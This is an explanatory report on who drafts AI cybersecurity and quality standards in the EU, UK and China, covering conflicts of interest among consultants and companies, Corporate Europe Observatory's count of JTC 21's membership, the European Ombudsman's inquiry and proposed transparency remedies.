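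In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the standards system that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal would also let companies use interim drafts to support conformity and make standards under EU law free to read. Four years would still have been too long for the AI Act, whose original deadline came three years and three months after the Commission's request.

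As of early December 2026, prEN 18282 is still a draft. German organisations could comment on it until 15 July, and the 12 weeks for national votes would have ended around the end of July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result. The catalogue page gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, just after the two bodies' target of the end of 2026.

The quality management standard was cited in the Official Journal 349 days after its enquiry started. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in late April 2027, a little over seven months before the duties start. A negative vote or an objection from the Commission could use up that time. The new dates are fixed, so if the standard is not ready by December 2027, providers will have to show that their security is "appropriate" without it.

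## Who drafts the rules: consultants, auditors and standards committees

The ETSI standard EN 304 223 grew out of a UK code of practice. Before the code existed, the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, paid outside organisations to work out what could go wrong with AI systems and what to do about it. Some of them sell the kind of advice and testing that the standard calls for. In the EU, the public can't reliably identify the employers and clients of the experts who write the AI Act's standards. People who build or attack AI systems for a living know which requirements make sense, but their work also gives them a stake in the wording.

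### From contract to standard in the UK

Grant Thornton UK, an accounting and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote DSIT's risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). It is based mainly on two literature reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of academic papers. They found that none of 100 earlier publications covered AI-specific risks at every stage of a system's life, so they mapped vulnerabilities to design, development, deployment and maintenance. They also included 23 examples of real and theoretical attacks.

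The assessors also interviewed two experts and five of Grant Thornton's clients, from insurance, banking and the media. Some organisations were unaware of the AI in their operations and its risks. Others knew about the risks but had nobody on staff who could assess them. A consulting firm has a commercial interest in finding organisations of the second kind, but the finding is plausible, and respondents to the government's later consultation also doubted that the market could supply enough skills. The assessors conceded that their choice of interviewees might have biased the results. Any such bias matters little for the list of vulnerabilities, which came from the literature.

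Mindgard, a company that sells automated attack testing for AI systems, compiled recommendations for dealing with the risks. DSIT published a draft code for comment in May 2024. It then hired Kainos, a software company that builds systems for public bodies, to write an implementation guide. Officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed every version, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). The code and the guide then went to ETSI.

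| Contributor | Contribution | Possible interest in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University | The list of vulnerabilities and the examples of attacks | Grant Thornton sells advice on risk |
| Mindgard | Recommended protections | It sells attack tests, so it gains if rules call for them |
| Respondents to the consultation | Changes to the draft | Many were trade associations, whose members would pay for compliance |
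| Kainos | The implementation guide | It builds software, so it may have to follow the code itself |
| DSIT and NCSC officials | The code, and the review of the guide | They want organisations to adopt a voluntary code, which favours modest demands |
| ETSI | The technical specification and the European standard | Its members include technology companies |

The contractors supplied evidence before the code was written and later a guide explaining it, while DSIT decided what the provisions would require. This is a sensible division of work, but the guide has more influence than its status suggests, because the provisions are too general to follow on their own.

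### What the 2024 consultation changed

DSIT received 123 responses between May and August 2024, 68 per cent of them from organisations. Of those who answered the question, 80 per cent supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. At least 83 per cent supported each of the twelve draft principles.

Respondents changed the text more than these figures suggest. DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models. It replaced "data controller", which has a different meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian". It also moved four provisions from "should" to "shall", including one on giving users accessible guidance and one on releasing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others check that a component is authentic. Only one provision, on restoring a system to a known good state, moved from "shall" to "should".

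DSIT weakened the provisions on testing. The draft had four on red teaming and related tests, but some respondents found them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. DSIT cut them to the two that the standard still has, on operators' tests and independent testers. The lack of a framework was a good reason not to prescribe particular attacks, but the standard should still have required a record of the attacks and the pass mark.

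DSIT also decided against adding sub-provisions, partly because it believed that a majority thought the code was detailed enough, but 45 per cent thought so, 32 per cent disagreed and 23 per cent didn't know. Even among satisfied respondents who explained their answer, the most common comment was a request for more detail. DSIT put the detail into the voluntary guide instead.

Respondents had also complained that "end-user" left out other people AI affects, so DSIT created the group "affected entities". The group's definition contains a stray "not", which is probably a slip. The same "not" appears in DSIT's explanation of the change, so nobody seems to have noticed it.

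DSIT published the regions where responding organisations had their headquarters, but not how many sold AI, sold security services or did neither, so it is impossible to tell which interests asked for the weaker testing provisions. Some respondents wanted a certification scheme, and DSIT replied that it was encouraging the assurance and certification sector to contribute to the global standard. It was therefore inviting firms that may one day charge for checking compliance to help write the requirements.

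### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI Act's standards, does not publish a list of its members. Its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers when they use information from the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the membership from public sources.

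Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* found 143 people on the standards committee JTC21 by searching LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21", then adding people whom others described as members and a few from conference pages. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 and civil society for 13. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four from Microsoft and four from IBM. Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY) each had several people on the committee. DEKRA, which tests and certifies products, had two, whom the report counted as company representatives.

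The list is incomplete, and CEO could not confirm that everyone on it was a member. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 people listed were members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the 57 missing people worked for either, to 68 per cent, if all of them did. CEO sees no reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their membership, because it can win them clients, so the count may overstate the consultants' share.

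In January 2025 the European Commission agreed that industry made up the majority of the committee's experts. A year later it cited a survey that seems to contradict this. The committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only participants can open, and the Commission did not give the number of replies.

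Both counts could fit much the same committee. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on a questionnaire and appear under "consultancies" in CEO's list. If only seven of CEO's 24 consultants did that and were counted as independent, companies and consultancies would fall from 78 of the 143 to 71, just under half. CEO's demand that consultants publicly declare their clients matters because, without those names, the same person can count as an independent expert or as the representative of an AI company.

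Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because national standards bodies cast the votes and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several of them. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made the same point in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that one company's experts from different countries had defended each other's comments. These accounts don't show how often such coordination happens.

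Some national committees publish their members, which is firmer evidence than LinkedIn. Industry had more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and civil society had two of the 89 seats on the British one. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work closely and at most five write the text, and a list of members would not identify those five.

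### How the Commission supervises the work

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission wrote that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, and could only endorse or reject the result. That was hard to reconcile with a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice described the Commission's duty to monitor the work in detail. By February 2026 the Commission accepted the duty, but still maintained that it could not interfere in the technical content if the procedure and the legal requirements were respected.

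Seven officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They attend meetings, explain the AI Act to the experts and comment on drafts, but do not write them.

For other laws, the Commission has used outside consultants to check finished standards. One was EY, which also works for technology companies and had people on JTC 21. For the AI Act, the Commission told CEO that EY would not take part, and it has since decided to use staff from its AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a trial and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

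The officials use the checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed for the consultants. It says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and anyone should be able to verify compliance objectively. The draft cybersecurity standard will be a good test of how strictly the officials apply these criteria, especially if it lets each provider choose its own pass mark.

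In-house review removes the consultants' conflict of interest but creates a milder one. The officials who judge the final text belong to the office that advised the drafters for years, and the Commission badly wants the standards finished. California's audit rules would bar an auditor who had advised on a security programme in that way from auditing it. A reviewer from the Joint Research Centre who took no part in the meetings would help. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

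### The Ombudsman's inquiry

CEO complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, on 16 July 2025. It asked that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

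On transparency, the Commission mainly argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argued that the ruling applies only after a standard is cited, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said it held no list of experts' affiliations, because the members' platform names only the national body that appointed each expert.

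Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her office's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), says the Commission took concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance before approval, and worked to increase civil society's role. Anjinho nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to promote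 openness in the standards bodies, and made a series of suggestions.

The news item two days later used a firmer word, "ensure", for what the European Ombudsman was asking the Commission to do about the standards bodies, but the suggestions do not bind the Commission. They also came too late for the quality management standard, EN 18286, which the Commission had cited in October. Anyone can now ask to read that standard as part of EU law, but not the minutes of its drafting meetings.

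### China's list of drafters

The preface to GB/T 45654-2025, China's generative AI standard, lists the organisations that took part in drafting it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, all of which develop AI models. Such a list can evidently be published even in a country whose regulators are not known for openness, and publication doesn't seem to have deterred the companies from taking part.

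But the list is of limited use because it doesn't link anyone to a particular clause. Companies that have to pass the test would welcome the merger of two software checks and the removal of the clause on chips. But revisions also normally simplify tests, and the officials overseeing the work may have wanted the changes for their own reasons. Readers can't tell from the preface which explanation is right.

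A Chinese company that helped set the 90 per cent mark may also write the questions used to test its own service, an advantage that European drafters mostly lack. The nearest European equivalent would be a provider that helped write prEN 18282 and then assessed its own product under internal control.

### Have drafters' interests changed a text?

There is little direct evidence about who drafts the rules. The best-documented case is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An anonymous expert who sat on both the international committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one. Adoption would have left companies already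 following ISO/IEC 42001 with little more to do to meet the Act's quality management requirements.

The attempt failed because the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using the international definition could have weighed harm to people against its own profits and opportunities. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what it could and wrote the rest itself. CEO puts the delay at more than a year.

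Some of CEO's interviewees suspected that technology companies welcomed the delay, but offered no proof. The push also has an innocent explanation, since a company that sells in fifty countries would prefer one standard to several. The definition of risk is even weaker evidence of the companies' influence. ISO's general standards on risk management used a similar definition long before ISO wrote any on AI, so it may not have come from technology companies. However, the same expert said that nobody at the international level challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law, which does reflect on the committee's make-up.

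The dispute shows how much depends on the first draft. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to international ones. Of the seven international standards for which CEO found a named editor, six had an editor from a company. The Commission caught a mismatch in a whole document that was widely disputed, but it is less likely to notice one loose clause in a draft that nobody disputes.

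In the UK, companies that sell attack tests would have gained from the four draft provisions on red teaming, so if any group's interest explains the cut to two, it was that of the organisations that would have had to pay for the tests. CEO's 55 per cent figure for "industry" combines groups with different interests. AI suppliers generally want rules that are cheap to meet, testing firms want compulsory tests, and consultants do well when clients can't work out a rule for themselves.

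Vague duties create demand for advice whether or not consultants wrote them. The AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" cybersecurity will bring work to Deloitte, but legislators chose that word, and they had good reason not to set a single number. The fact that a firm profits from a vague clause is therefore poor evidence that it influenced the clause. The free guide that Kainos wrote, if it is useful, reduces the need to hire a consultant.

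There is little evidence that drafters' interests change a text, perhaps because they seldom do or because the records that would show it are out of reach. To find out which, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each, and each commenter's employer and clients. For JTC 21, only participants can see most of this, and there may be no record of the clients.

### Comparing the remedies

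There is a strong case for keeping practitioners on standards committees. A committee without anyone who has attacked AI systems could easily write a standard that a system can meet by withstanding a fixed list of old attacks, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable. The Commission adds that suppliers are the main users of the standards and have to be able to apply them. The remedies therefore have to limit the influence of members' interests without losing their expertise.

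Disclosing employers and clients is the easiest option. Three national committees and China's standards body already publish names or organisations. A consultant who owes a client confidentiality could decline the seat, or the client could send its own employee. Disclosure would settle disputes like the one over who has the majority in JTC 21. It would not reveal future interests, because a firm that plans to sell tests under a standard next year has no client to declare yet.

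Publishing minutes and comments would do more, since they link people to specific changes. CEN and CENELEC's commercial objection is reasonable for full drafts, which are close to the product they sell. It is much weaker for agendas, attendance lists and the reasons for rejecting comments, which are not what people buy a standard for. Publication might make participants speak less freely or settle matters before the meeting, as some already do. A workable compromise would be to publish each comment with its author's affiliation when the standard goes to public enquiry, so that outsiders could use the information while the text could still change.

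Funded seats on standards committees bring in people whom companies won't pay to attend. The Commission gives four organisations representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses a combined average of about 4.2 million euros a year for their work on all standards, not only those for AI. The money has had some effect, as the small business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. But these organisations have no vote, and the trade unions' 366,000 euros a year has to cover every subject on which the EU writes standards. For a cybersecurity standard, the money would be best spent on university researchers who attack AI systems and have nothing to sell.

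The Commission's in-house review works as a backstop, as the ISO/IEC 42001 case showed, but by the time officials receive a finished text, the EU needs it urgently. Rejecting it then could leave providers without a standard when their duties begin. The trial review of February 2025 was useful because it came early enough for the drafters to respond.

Barring drafters from later testing under their own rules would most directly address the worry that a firm writes a test in order to sell it. European Commission expert groups have a broader rule, which requires members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission has rejected applying it to JTC 21, where it would exclude every company that supplies AI systems. A bar on assessors alone would leave the suppliers in place, but specialists in attacking AI are scarce and most would presumably choose to sell tests rather than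 write standards, so the committee would lose the people who know most about testing. A limited version makes more sense. For example, a firm that drafted the clause on acceptance criteria could stay out of certification under that standard for its first two years, or accept that another assessor will recheck a random sample of its work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

Two organisations would prefer to leave fewer questions to standards committees. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer group BEUC proposes a law that would list areas where standards must not be used to support EU legislation, such as the definition of fundamental rights or ethical values. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret the Act's protections of fundamental rights.

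This proposal suits bias or fairness better than security. Engineers are the right people to write the test for whether an assistant opened the wrong record, but how many wrong records are tolerable and who bears the harm are not technical questions. If the AI Act's legislators had required every provider to publish its attack success rate and its reasons for accepting that rate, the committee could have concentrated on measuring it, and the affected people could have argued about whether it was acceptable.
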